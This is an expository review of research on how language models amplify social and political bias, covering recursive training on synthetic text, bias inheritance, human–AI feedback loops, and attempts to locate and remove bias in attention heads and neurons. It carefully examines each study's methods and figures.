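Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had already proposed this explanation for human stereotypes about groups that do not differ. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased* reports that sharing information helps when one option is better, but amplifies early chance results when several are equally good, even among ideally rational learners.

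The hiring game is therefore good evidence that models can create a bias, and the bias they created was stronger than the human baseline. This finding does not readily extend to the studies in which models invented patients or workers, because those studies gave the model no feedback and usually started a new conversation for each request, so it had no early successes to learn from.

### Access to snapshots and training data

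The hiring game requires only ordinary access to a commercial model, but the other experiments in this section require material that companies rarely release.

| Experiment | What outside researchers would need |
| --- | --- |
| Change the text late in pretraining | A late snapshot with its optimiser state, the remaining text in its original order, and the training code |
| Compare stages of post-training | The base model and a snapshot after each later step |
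| Swap the fine-tuning data | At least two base models, both sets of examples and the training settings |
| Measure the effect of chance | The same material, and enough computing power for several runs |

The optimiser state is the set of running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. Without it, a resumed run would differ from the original even if it used the same text.

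Meta published both the base and the chat version of Llama 3.1, which made Cheung's comparison possible. It did not publish the training text or a snapshot after each step. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in these studies, outsiders have access only to the finished assistant. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some models, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer did with GPT-4.1 mini, but this adds a stage to a finished assistant without changing the earlier ones.

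Partial retraining takes much less computing time than starting again. Biderman and colleagues used about 33,500 GPU-hours to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, so repeating the last 7% would take roughly 2,300. Partially retraining a leading commercial model would cost far more, and few outsiders could afford it even if they had the files. A developer could instead run the experiment to an outside researcher's specification and release only the resulting models' answers, which would keep the training text private.

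## Models trained on model output, and people who learn from models

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data. If each model exaggerates patterns in its training data and the next model trains on its output, a small skew could grow with every generation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the danger as greater than with ordinary model output, because synthetic text goes straight into training and each round compounds the bias from the last. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares the process to human culture, which each generation learns from the one before.

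### Eleven generations of GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, ran this loop with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They measured political slant rather than a group attribute, but the same loop could affect any measurable skew.

1. They took 1,518 American news articles from 2012 to 2018. A third came from outlets that the ratings company AllSides classed as left-leaning, a third from the centre and a third from the right.
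2. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles to produce generation 0.
3. They gave generation 0 each article's headline and then its text in blocks of 64 tokens. After each prompt the model wrote 64 tokens of its own, and these pieces together made a synthetic article.
4. They fine-tuned generation 1 on the 1,518 synthetic articles, and continued in the same way up to generation 10.

A second model, RoBERTa, classified the articles as left, centre or right. It was trained on other articles from the same collection and had a macro F1 score of 0.92 on human-written test articles. (F1 combines precision, the share of articles given a label that should have it, with recall, the share of articles that should have the label that are given it. Macro F1 averages this over the three labels.) Each label describes an article's outlet rather than the article itself, so RoBERTa learned to recognise what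 kind of outlet had published a text.

| Articles | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 5.3% | 47.9% | 46.8% |
| Generation 0 | About 11% | About 35% | 53.7% |
| Generation 6 | Almost none | About a third | 67.6% |

The figures for the left are what remains after subtracting the other two. The right-leaning share peaked at generation 6 and then stabilised.

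Fine-tuning GPT-2 on balanced articles increased its slant to the right, which surprised Wang and colleagues. But the left-leaning share seems to have grown by almost as much while the centre shrank, so the model had become more partisan in both directions. Only the later generations had a growing right-leaning share and a shrinking left-leaning one. Generation 0 was already 20 points further right than the articles it was fine-tuned on, and training later generations on model output added another 14.

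Some of that increase may come from generating the text deterministically, which normally means at a temperature of 0. A model that assigns a slightly higher probability to a right-leaning continuation than to a left-leaning one will always produce the right-leaning one, and the next model will never be trained on the alternative. Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 would show how much of the slant depends on deterministic generation.

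The classifier is another weak point, because the later generations' text was unlike anything in its training data. One of the original articles, from NBC News, explained why Donald Trump would find it hard to retreat on immigration. RoBERTa gave it a 99% probability of being left-leaning. It classed generation 0's version as centrist and generation 4's, which called Trump "a man of action", as right-leaning. By generation 10 the text was largely the words "the president" repeated, and RoBERTa still gave it a 58% probability of leaning right. Wang and colleagues also read the articles and noticed that "undocumented immigrants" had become "illegal immigrants" in generation 0, so the evidence for a shift in this example does not come from the classifier alone.

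The direction of the drift is probably weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 had no post-training, and Wang and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT and Gemini leaned left. The experiment also seems to have run each condition only once, since six conditions with 11 generations each account for all 66 model versions. A second run might have drifted more, less or in another direction.

### Model collapse and three countermeasures

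Researchers already knew that training on model output can damage a model. In "model collapse", successive models lose the rarer parts of their original data and their output deteriorates. The usual explanation is sampling error. Suppose one kind of story makes up 0.1% of a model's output. A random sample of 1,518 articles will contain no such story 22% of the time, and a model trained on that sample cannot learn it.

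GPT-2 collapsed in this experiment. Wang and colleagues scored each sentence from 0 (noise) to 3 (clean) with a program that detects gibberish. One article about Islamic State scored 2.81 in the original, 2.58 in generation 0, 2.01 in generation 4 and 1.24 in generation 10. Perplexity, a more common measure of quality, generally improved over the generations because repetitive text is easy to predict.

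They tried three countermeasures, each of which other researchers had proposed:

- **Overfitting.** Each model went through its training data 25 times instead of five, without the usual restraint on large weights. This slowed the slant in early generations but did not stop it later, and the text became even worse.
- **Preservation.** A random 10% of the real articles went into every round. Text quality held up, and 41.9% of generation 10's articles leaned right.
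- **Accumulation.** Each model learned from the real articles and all the synthetic ones so far. Quality again held up, and 42.7% of generation 10's articles leaned right. The real articles would by then have been one of 11 equally large sets, or 9% of the data, which may be why the result is so close to that of preservation.

Preservation and accumulation therefore left the model less slanted than GPT-2 had been before any fine-tuning, though still more slanted than the real articles.

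According to the abstract, amplification nevertheless persists when researchers prevent collapse. The clearest evidence comes from a second experiment, which began with 1,518 articles from centrist outlets only. With preservation, the centrist share rose from 72.9% in generation 0 to 88.2% in generation 10. This is amplification relative to the generation 0 model, but the model was still less centrist than the training data, which was 100% centrist. The preserved articles were all centrist, so one would expect them to raise the share.

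Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that slant can grow without sampling error. In a simulation, they drew 100,000 numbers from a symmetric curve centred on 0.5 and fitted a new curve to them, giving extra weight to numbers that were likely under a skewed "pre-trained" curve. They then drew 100,000 numbers from the fitted curve, weighted each by the curve's height at that point, fitted again, and repeated this for ten generations. The curve moved towards 0.6 and became narrower. Without the weights, it stayed where it was.

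The samples are large enough to make sampling error negligible, but the weights make drift inevitable. Weighting numbers drawn from a curve by the curve's height is equivalent to squaring the curve, as a temperature of 0.5 does to a model's probabilities. By this calculation, the average should be 0.571 after the first fit, 0.583 after the second and 0.591 after the third. Ordinary fine-tuning does not weight examples this way, and the unweighted simulation did not drift. The simulation describes what would happen if a model gave extra weight to text to which it already assigned high probability, but it has not been shown that GPT-2 did so.

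### The neurons that changed with the slant

Wang and colleagues then looked inside the 66 versions of GPT-2 for signs that slant and collapse have different causes. They examined 9,216 neurons, which were the 768 outputs of the MLP in each of the 12 layers. For each neuron j they fitted the regression

Δy = α + β × Δx,

where Δx is the change in the neuron's weight from one generation to the next and Δy is the change in either the slant or the quality of the text. A neuron counted as related to the outcome if β differed from zero at the 5% level.

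| Quantity measured in each neuron | Related to slant | Related to text quality | Related to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 3,243 | 1,033 | 389 |
| Activation | 3,062 | 2 | – |

They conclude that distinct groups of neurons drive the two problems, which therefore probably have different mechanisms.

At the 5% level, about 461 of the 9,216 neurons would pass by chance if none were related to the outcome. Wang and colleagues adjusted the tests for correlation between successive generations but report no correction for the number of tests. Seven times as many neurons as expected by chance passed for slant, and just over twice as many for quality, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the tests are roughly independent.

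The count of two suggests that the neurons do not change independently. If they did, there should be hundreds of false positives even if no neuron's activation were related to text quality. A count of two is possible if neurons change together, because nearly all of them may then pass or fail at once. In that case, 3,062 could also be misleading. Wang and colleagues call the contrast between 3,062 and two particularly strong evidence of separate pathways, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust the counts.

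The small overlap is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the 3,243 neurons and the 1,033 neurons were unrelated random selections from 9,216, about 364 would appear in both. The actual overlap was 389, which is consistent with the selections being unrelated, but also with both consisting mostly of noise.

Even two reliable and completely separate lists would not prove that there are two mechanisms. Suppose that always choosing the most likely token causes both the slant and the loss of quality. It might first eliminate the less common political framing and only later, when little variety is left, produce repeated words. The slant would then change mostly in early generations and the quality mostly in later ones. Weights that changed early would correlate with the slant and weights that changed late with quality, even though one process caused both changes. In the experiment, the slant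 did level off after generation 6, and the text was largely incoherent by generation 10.

Each model learns from the previous one's text, so a change in the output may also cause a change in a neuron. To find out whether a neuron contributes to the slant, researchers would have to intervene on it, for example by ablating it. Wang and colleagues did not try this, but they suggest manipulating these neurons in future work.

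### Bias inheritance

Developers are more likely to add some synthetic examples to real ones than to train a model only on its own output for ten generations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this mixing in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They use "bias inheritance" to mean the spread and growth of bias when a model learns from such a mixture.

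For gender, the real data were biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, with equal numbers of men and women. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote additional biographies, and the researchers fine-tuned the same model on mixtures in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples were synthetic. A neutral prompt asked for a biography of, say, a dentist without specifying gender. Other prompts named a gender, an age or a culture, gave only a first name, or described two colleagues and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". For culture, the researchers did the same with survey questions, which the model answered as a person influenced by Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture.

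They then gave the fine-tuned models ten kinds of task:

- **Salaries.** The models recommended higher salaries for both men and women after training on synthetic text, but the increase was larger for men, so the pay gap widened for nearly all the kinds of prompt.
- **Recognising occupations.** Accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's. Li and colleagues describe this as a widening gap too, but the models were more accurate for women throughout (roughly 84.5% to 87%, compared with 80% to 82% for men), so the gap narrowed.
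- **Hiring.** When choosing among eight equally qualified candidates with different names, the models picked Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often.
- **Detecting offensive text.** Models became worse at tasks directly about prejudice, such as recognising misogyny. A small share of synthetic text (10% or 20%) generally improved less closely related tasks, such as spotting spam.

The direction of the effect depended on the model. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, behaved like Llama on salaries and also hired fewer women after the training. GPT-4o mini did the opposite when half of its 89,600 training biographies were synthetic. It set higher salaries for women and lower salaries for men, and it hired more women. Because it had already favoured women in hiring and men in pay, its hiring bias grew and its pay bias shrank. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1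 also shifted towards women. A developer who knows only that the training data contain synthetic text therefore cannot predict which group will benefit.

Li and colleagues conjecture three causes. The first is that a model's answers about values differ from those of real people, especially people from Arabic and Chinese cultures. The second is an imbalance in the synthetic data. When the prompt left gender open, Llama made most of the people women in every profession except architecture. The third is a general difference between synthetic and real text, which is visible in the model's internal representations of them.

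The imbalance does not explain the salaries well. The model raised men's salaries by more, even though the new examples included more female professors and software engineers. The pay gap also widened when the prompts specified each person's gender. Li and colleagues suspect that the skew from pretraining outweighed the new examples, but they did not vary the pretraining data.

Each proposed cause led to a remedy:

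| Remedy | Where it worked best | Where it was weaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a warning before synthetic text that it may contain bias | Gender, simple classification | Hiring, cultural bias |
| Replace names, pronouns and cultural labels with neutral terms | Small shares of synthetic text, openly stated attributes | Subtler bias, large shares |
| Penalise differences between the internal representations of real and synthetic text | Classification, salaries | Some kinds of bias when half the text was synthetic |

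No remedy worked consistently. GPT-4o mini still treated men and women differently after pronouns were masked. Even when a remedy helps, its success does not confirm the suspected cause, because a remedy can change more than one thing. Masking pronouns, for example, changes both the balance between groups and the style of the text.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

In the main run of the GPT-2 experiment, synthetic articles replaced all the human ones after generation 0. Li and colleagues also ran a five-round loop, but they added 3,600 new real biographies each round and made half of the mixture synthetic. The pay gap still grew from round to round, although men's and women's average salaries each changed by only a few thousand dollars. Accuracy in recognising occupations declined for both men and women.

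A simple calculation shows why human text can limit amplification without removing it. Suppose 60% of the people in some human text are men, and every model raises the odds of a person being male in its training data to the power 1.2, as sampling at a temperature of 0.83 would. The first model learns only from human text, and later ones learn from a mixture of human text and the previous model's output.

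| Human text in each later round | Men in the first model's output | Men in the tenth model's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 92% |
| 10% | 62% | 82% |
| 50% | 62% | 65% |

The share approaches 100% with no human text but levels off at about 65% when half the text is human, because at that point the human examples lower the share as much as the model raises it. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the pay gap in Li's experiment would also have levelled off.

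Human text in the training data pulls the model's output towards that text's own composition. The preserved news articles reduced GPT-2's slant to the right because they were more balanced than the model, and the all-centrist articles pulled it towards the centre. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the preserved articles to counteract the bias, but warn that a less representative selection could bring back model collapse.

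Research that looks only at model collapse also supports keeping human text in the training data. In the studies that Wang and colleagues review, a small share of real data slowed collapse but didn't fully prevent it, and shares of 50% or 80% stopped it in a model similar to GPT-2. Filtering the synthetic text had mixed results.

Unlike the GPT-2 experiment, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* includes a control model trained repeatedly on human-written text. The paper's measure of bias is the equal-opportunity gap, which compares how often a model correctly recognises men's and women's occupations. With human text, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13. With synthetic text, it reached 14 to 20, depending on the set-up, and generally increased before the model's score on a general-knowledge test had fallen significantly. A developer who monitored only that score would notice the problem late.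 The timing does not prove that bias and collapse have separate causes, since bias may be an earlier symptom of the same cause.

Bias need not grow indefinitely. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed Google's Gemma-2-2b-it through three generations of synthetic instructions and reports that bias moved towards a level that did not depend on the starting point. If this holds more widely, a heavily skewed starting set would become less skewed over time. The title of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) also suggests that bias would not keep growing, since repeating an idempotent process changes nothing further.

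### People who learn from a biased system

People can also pass on bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and decide whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

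The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers. It labelled 65% of new groups "more sad", so it had amplified the bias of the people who taught it. They tested why by changing the labels:

| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | "More sad" labels | "More sad" in the classifier's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, with 3% switched | 97% | 53% | 53% |
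| Participants' answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random labels with a slight bias | 50% | 53% | 100% |

The classifier relied more on the most common answer when the faces revealed less about the label. Hall and colleagues had found the same pattern in networks that could not yet recognise objects.

New participants then did the task with the classifier's help. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had shown no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last block. These first answers were not copied, because participants gave them before seeing the classifier's answer for that group of faces.

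Other participants worked with human answers, or received false information about their partner:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in the last block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| Classifier | Human | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| Humans | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| Humans | Human | 11.3% | No significant increase |

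Both the label and the answers had an effect. People were more willing to defer to a partner they believed was an AI, and the classifier's answers were more biased than those of the human partners, who had said "more sad" 55% of the time.

In a test closer to social bias, 100 people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time. After they looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, they picked him 38% of the time. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. The pictures made people more biased, but people still chose the white man far less often than white men appeared in the pictures.

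Participants' judgement also improved after they worked with an accurate algorithm. Their average error in a task with moving dots fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. None of these experiments used a language model, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects last.

### Hiring with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied the screening of job applicants, a task for which employers already use AI. Their 528 participants were members of the American public recruited online, not professional recruiters. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants. Two applicants were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unsuitable, so participants who noticed this had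 to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other.

The AI recommendations were simulated, which let the researchers set the bias. For the moderate level they copied the average preference of three real language models that match résumés to job descriptions. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | Favoured white applicants: AI | Favoured white applicants: participants |
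| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| No white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants passed on the AI's bias but did not amplify it. Results for low-status jobs were similar. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them.

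The design probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow an AI. The four applicants were equally good and participants had to choose between two groups, so only the AI's recommendation could break the tie. Accepting it is reasonable for someone who doesn't know it is biased. The experiment doesn't show whether people would choose a worse applicant on an AI's recommendation, which would be stronger evidence of lost judgement.

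Some participants took an Implicit Association Test about race and status before choosing. They chose applicants who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues see this as a reason to test bias training further.

### The links of the loop

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the hiring experiment, warns that feedback loops could also affect policing and education. A complete loop would involve several steps, and the evidence for them varies.

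| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A system exaggerates bias in human data | Shown directly for the face classifier, and for language models in a few comparisons with training text |
| Developers train new models on synthetic text | Established practice; Li and colleagues cite one model for which it was over half the fine-tuning data |
| The new model is more biased than the old one | Shown in several small models, but the direction varies and human text limits the effect |
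| People become more biased after using the system | Shown for faces and pictures within one session |
| People follow a biased system's recommendations | Shown with simulated hiring advice |
| The change lasts and affects what people later write or decide without the system | Inferred |
| A model trained on these people's output is more biased than the first | Inferred |

None of these studies trained a second system on answers from people whom the first had influenced. The face task would be an easy place to start. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered "more sad" 61% of the time in the last block, compared with 53% for the people whose answers trained the original classifier. Training a new classifier on the later answers would show whether it exceeds the original's 65%. Having the participants return a week later to judge new faces on their own would show whether the bias lasts long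 enough to enter the next set of training data.

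## Searching for the attention heads and neurons responsible

Altering parts of a finished open model takes far less compute than repeating a stage of training. Researchers can switch off an attention head, or copy in a value from another run, as Ahsan and colleagues did with patients' gender. Since 2020, several teams have used such experiments to look for a small set of components responsible for a model's stereotypes.

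### The nurse and the man

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues were the first to use causal mediation analysis to search for the attention heads and neurons responsible for gender bias, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They borrowed the method from the study of medical treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may affect the disease too. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a change to one word of the input, and the mediator is a head or a neuron.

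One of their prompts for GPT-2 was "The nurse said that". They measured bias by the ratio

y = P(he) / P(she),

or, for a stereotypically male profession, P(she) / P(he). They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and calculated three effects:

- total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1
- direct effect = y(man, with the component kept at its "nurse" value) / y(nurse) − 1
- indirect effect = y(nurse, with the component set to its "man" value) / y(nurse) − 1

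The first two rows of the table come from the study. The last two are invented, to show what one influential neuron might do.

| Word in the prompt | Neuron's value from | P(he) | P(she) | y | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nurse | nurse | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 | – |
| man | man | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 | Total: 92.6 |
| man | nurse | 31.3% | 2.4% | 13.04 | Direct: 92.2 |
| nurse | man | 4.0% | 20.0% | 0.20 | Indirect: 0.4 |

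Vig and colleagues averaged these effects over 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so GPT-2 had learned the association in training.

A "neuron" here is any one of the numbers that represent a word at a given layer. Copying 4% of these numbers from the "man" run had as much effect as copying all of them. More than half of this 4% were in the word embeddings (the representations that enter the first layer) or in the first layer.

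They used a different task for attention heads, adapted from WinoBias. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", ending the sentence with "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and ending it with "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and copied the heads' attention weights from one run to the other. Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads reproduced the effect of all 144, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12.

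The heads acted largely independently, since their separate effects added up to roughly their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. But some of the difference may be arithmetic, because the effects are changes to a ratio, which multiply rather than add. If 40 neurons each raised the ratio by 10% without interacting, their separate effects would add up to 4, but their joint effect would be 1.1⁴⁰ − 1, or about 44.

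A large total effect doesn't require a stereotype. If GPT-2 gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", y would be 1, and changing "nurse" to "man" would still have an effect of 12.1, because "he" is the usual pronoun for a man. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore represent the ordinary meaning of "man" rather than a prejudice about nurses.

The study did not measure amplification relative to training data either. In the nurse example, "he" gets 12% of the combined probability of "he" and "she". If 88% of the nurses in GPT-2's training text were women, the model would be matching that proportion exactly. The closest thing to an outside baseline was crowd ratings of how male or female each profession seemed. These ratings correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with the logarithm of the total effect, which shows that GPT-2 and people had similar stereotypes but does not show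 whose were stronger.

### Two ways to choose heads

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) returned to GPT-2 small and the profession prompts to test whether identifying the responsible heads helps reduce the bias. They compared three ways of selecting heads. Vig's method tests heads one at a time. The second method removes connections between components one by one and keeps those that affect the choice of pronoun. The third, DiffMask+, searches all the heads at once for a small set that changes the pronoun a great deal and other predictions as little as possible. Five heads ranked in the top ten under all three methods.

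They then fine-tuned only the selected heads on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In the table, bias scores above 0.50 indicate a preference for stereotypes, and lower perplexity is better.

| Part of GPT-2 small that they fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 23.7 |
| Ten heads chosen by DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 27.8 |
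| Ten random other heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 27.7 |
| Attention in the last four layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 26.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 34.2 |

The choice of heads mattered on CrowS-Pairs, where fine-tuning random heads did not help, but on WinoBias random heads did at least as well as the chosen ones. The loss of general ability was the same for chosen and random heads, so it probably came from the fine-tuning itself.

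Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, chose heads by a gradient instead of by patching. They multiplied each head's output by a dial m, where 1 leaves the head as it is and 0 switches it off. Their measure of bias, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), compares how close words such as "doctor" and "emotional" are to female and male words inside the model, and is zero if there is no difference. Each head's bias score is

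b = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m,

the rate at which the measured bias changes as the dial moves. A positive score means that turning the head down slightly would reduce the bias. In BERT-base, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores.

| Heads switched off in BERT | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| Three with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
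| Three at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Switching off the top three heads removed about a tenth of the measured bias and did little damage to the model. Switching off the other 42 as well removed no more bias and damaged the model. One reason may be that a gradient describes the effect of a small change to a head, while switching a head off is a large change, and the other heads' scores may also change as heads are switched off.

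The results also depended on the measure. When Yang and colleagues tested BERT's choice of pronouns instead, switching off the top 40 heads reduced the association of men with science and women with arts from 0.97 to 0.33. The association of men with careers and women with family did not change when they switched off ten heads, but it rose from 1.39 to 1.57 when they switched off all 45.

Both teams treat equality as the neutral point, so their scores can reveal a stereotype but not amplification.

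### Components that recognise a stereotype

A component may respond to stereotypes without making the model produce them. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) reports a clear case of this in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B.

D'Souza first looked for single neurons in GPT-2 that were much more active for a stereotypical word than for an opposite or unrelated one. For example, the three words used after "The Hispanic is usually" were "dirty", "clean" and "paper". Some activation ratios exceeded 700,000, probably because the activation for one of the other words was close to zero. Switching off the most extreme neurons one at a time changed the probability of the stereotype by 0.03% or less on average, and made the stereotype more likely in over 40% of cases.

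The second search used a probe, a small separate network trained to extract information from a model's internal values. D'Souza trained the probe to identify which sentence in a pair was the stereotype, using the outputs of the attention heads. It was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza then estimated each head's Shapley value, its average contribution to the probe's accuracy when the heads are added in many random orders, and did the same for neurons inside the most important heads. Without roughly the top 5% of neurons, the probe did no better than chance.

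Switching off high-scoring neurons in the language models themselves had almost no effect on the bias. The StereoSet score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to its opposite, so 50 is neutral.

| Model | StereoSet score before | After | Preference for meaningful sentences before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 55.97 | 55.85 | 90.78% | 90.66% |
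| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.22 | 57.68 | 91.14% | 90.97% |

The intervention removed 2% of GPT-2's excess over 50 and 7% of Llama's. D'Souza attributes the small effect to redundancy, since a signal removed from one place can still reach the output by another route. In GPT-2, a probe could recognise stereotypes 73% of the time from the word embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them.

The probe may have learned something other than stereotypes. If stereotypical sentences contain more unpleasant words, for instance, a probe could classify them accurately by detecting unpleasantness. The neurons it relied on would then have little to do with why the model associates a word with a group.

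### Removing part of a head

An attention head often has several functions, so switching one off can damage abilities unrelated to bias. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tried to remove only the part of a head's output that differs between "he" and "she". The July 2026 pilot study tested BERT, GPT-2 and a smaller version of each.

The method, ROBIN, first ranks the heads. It calculates how strongly the model's prediction of the pronoun depends on each head's attention weights, then combines the average of these gradients with the average of their squares. Next it runs up to 400 WinoBias sentences in a "he" and a "she" version and records the difference in each selected head's output. The four directions that account for most of these differences form the rows of a matrix V. Whenever the model runs, ROBIN replaces the head's output x with

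x′ = x − VᵀVx,

which deletes the part of x that lies along those four directions and keeps the rest. The gap in the table is the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. The language-modelling scores are perplexities, or pseudo-perplexities for the BERT models, so lower is better.

| Model | Gap before | 20 heads off | ROBIN on 20 heads | Language modelling before | 20 heads off | ROBIN on 20 heads |
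| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

ROBIN reduced the gap about as much as switching off whole heads in three of the four models, and did far less damage. The two methods' rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so ROBIN's advantage probably comes from how it changes the heads rather than which ones it selects.

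It is less clear that these are bias heads. The ranking averages over both versions of a sentence, so a head that helps to predict any pronoun can score highly even if it treats "he" and "she" alike. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), an audit of head attribution, examines what such scores identify. The gap has a similar weakness, because a model that gave "he" 60% and "she" 40% for every occupation would have a gap of 20 points without any occupational stereotype.

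Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and acknowledges that the repair may be specific to WinoBias sentences. On StereoSet, both models' scores moved slightly away from neutral, BERT's from 54.75 to 55.75 and GPT-2's from 60.16 to 61.68.

### Bias neurons in four languages

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, November 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the largest and newest models in these component searches. The study used English, Chinese, German and Filipino and covered seven kinds of bias, including gender, age, religion and disability.

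Their prompts had a gap to fill, as in "[blank] are always too sensitive about things", with a more stereotypical answer ("Women") and a less stereotypical one ("Men"). To score an MLP neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w in 20 steps:

score = (w/20) × Σ ∂[P(Women) − P(Men)]/∂w, summed over the 20 steps.

The sum estimates how much the neuron contributes to the difference between the answers. It improves on a single gradient like Yang's because it covers the whole range between off and on. Gamboa and colleagues then set the 500 highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions that give too little information to choose between two people, so that the right answer is "unknown". Bias on BBQ is

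s = (share of wrong answers) × [2 × (stereotypical answers / all answers that name a person) − 1].

For example, if a model answers "unknown" 40 times in 100, picks the stereotypical person 50 times and the other person 10 times, then s = 0.6 × (2 × 50/60 − 1) = 0.4.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy on general tests before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
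| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Llama's bias fell by 85%, the largest reduction in the study, but its accuracy also fell by ten points. A model that answers BBQ at random gets a bias score of zero, because it names the stereotypical person and the other person equally often. Some of Llama's apparent improvement could therefore come from damage to its ability to answer the questions. Switching off 500 random neurons for comparison would have helped to check this, but the study didn't include that control.

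It does include a comparison with another method, which selects neurons that are active mainly for one kind of biased text. Switching these neurons off reduced bias by only 1% to 20%. As in D'Souza's experiment, the components that responded to stereotypes influenced the answers less than one might expect.

Gamboa and colleagues also tracked the neurons through eight snapshots of OLMo's post-training. The neurons' distribution across layers hardly changed, and the team concludes that the model learns its patterns of bias largely in pretraining. But this distribution does not measure how biased the output is. The excess of women in OLMo 3's stories grew during post-training, so a skew may grow even if the components involved stay in the same layers.

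### Why the locations differ

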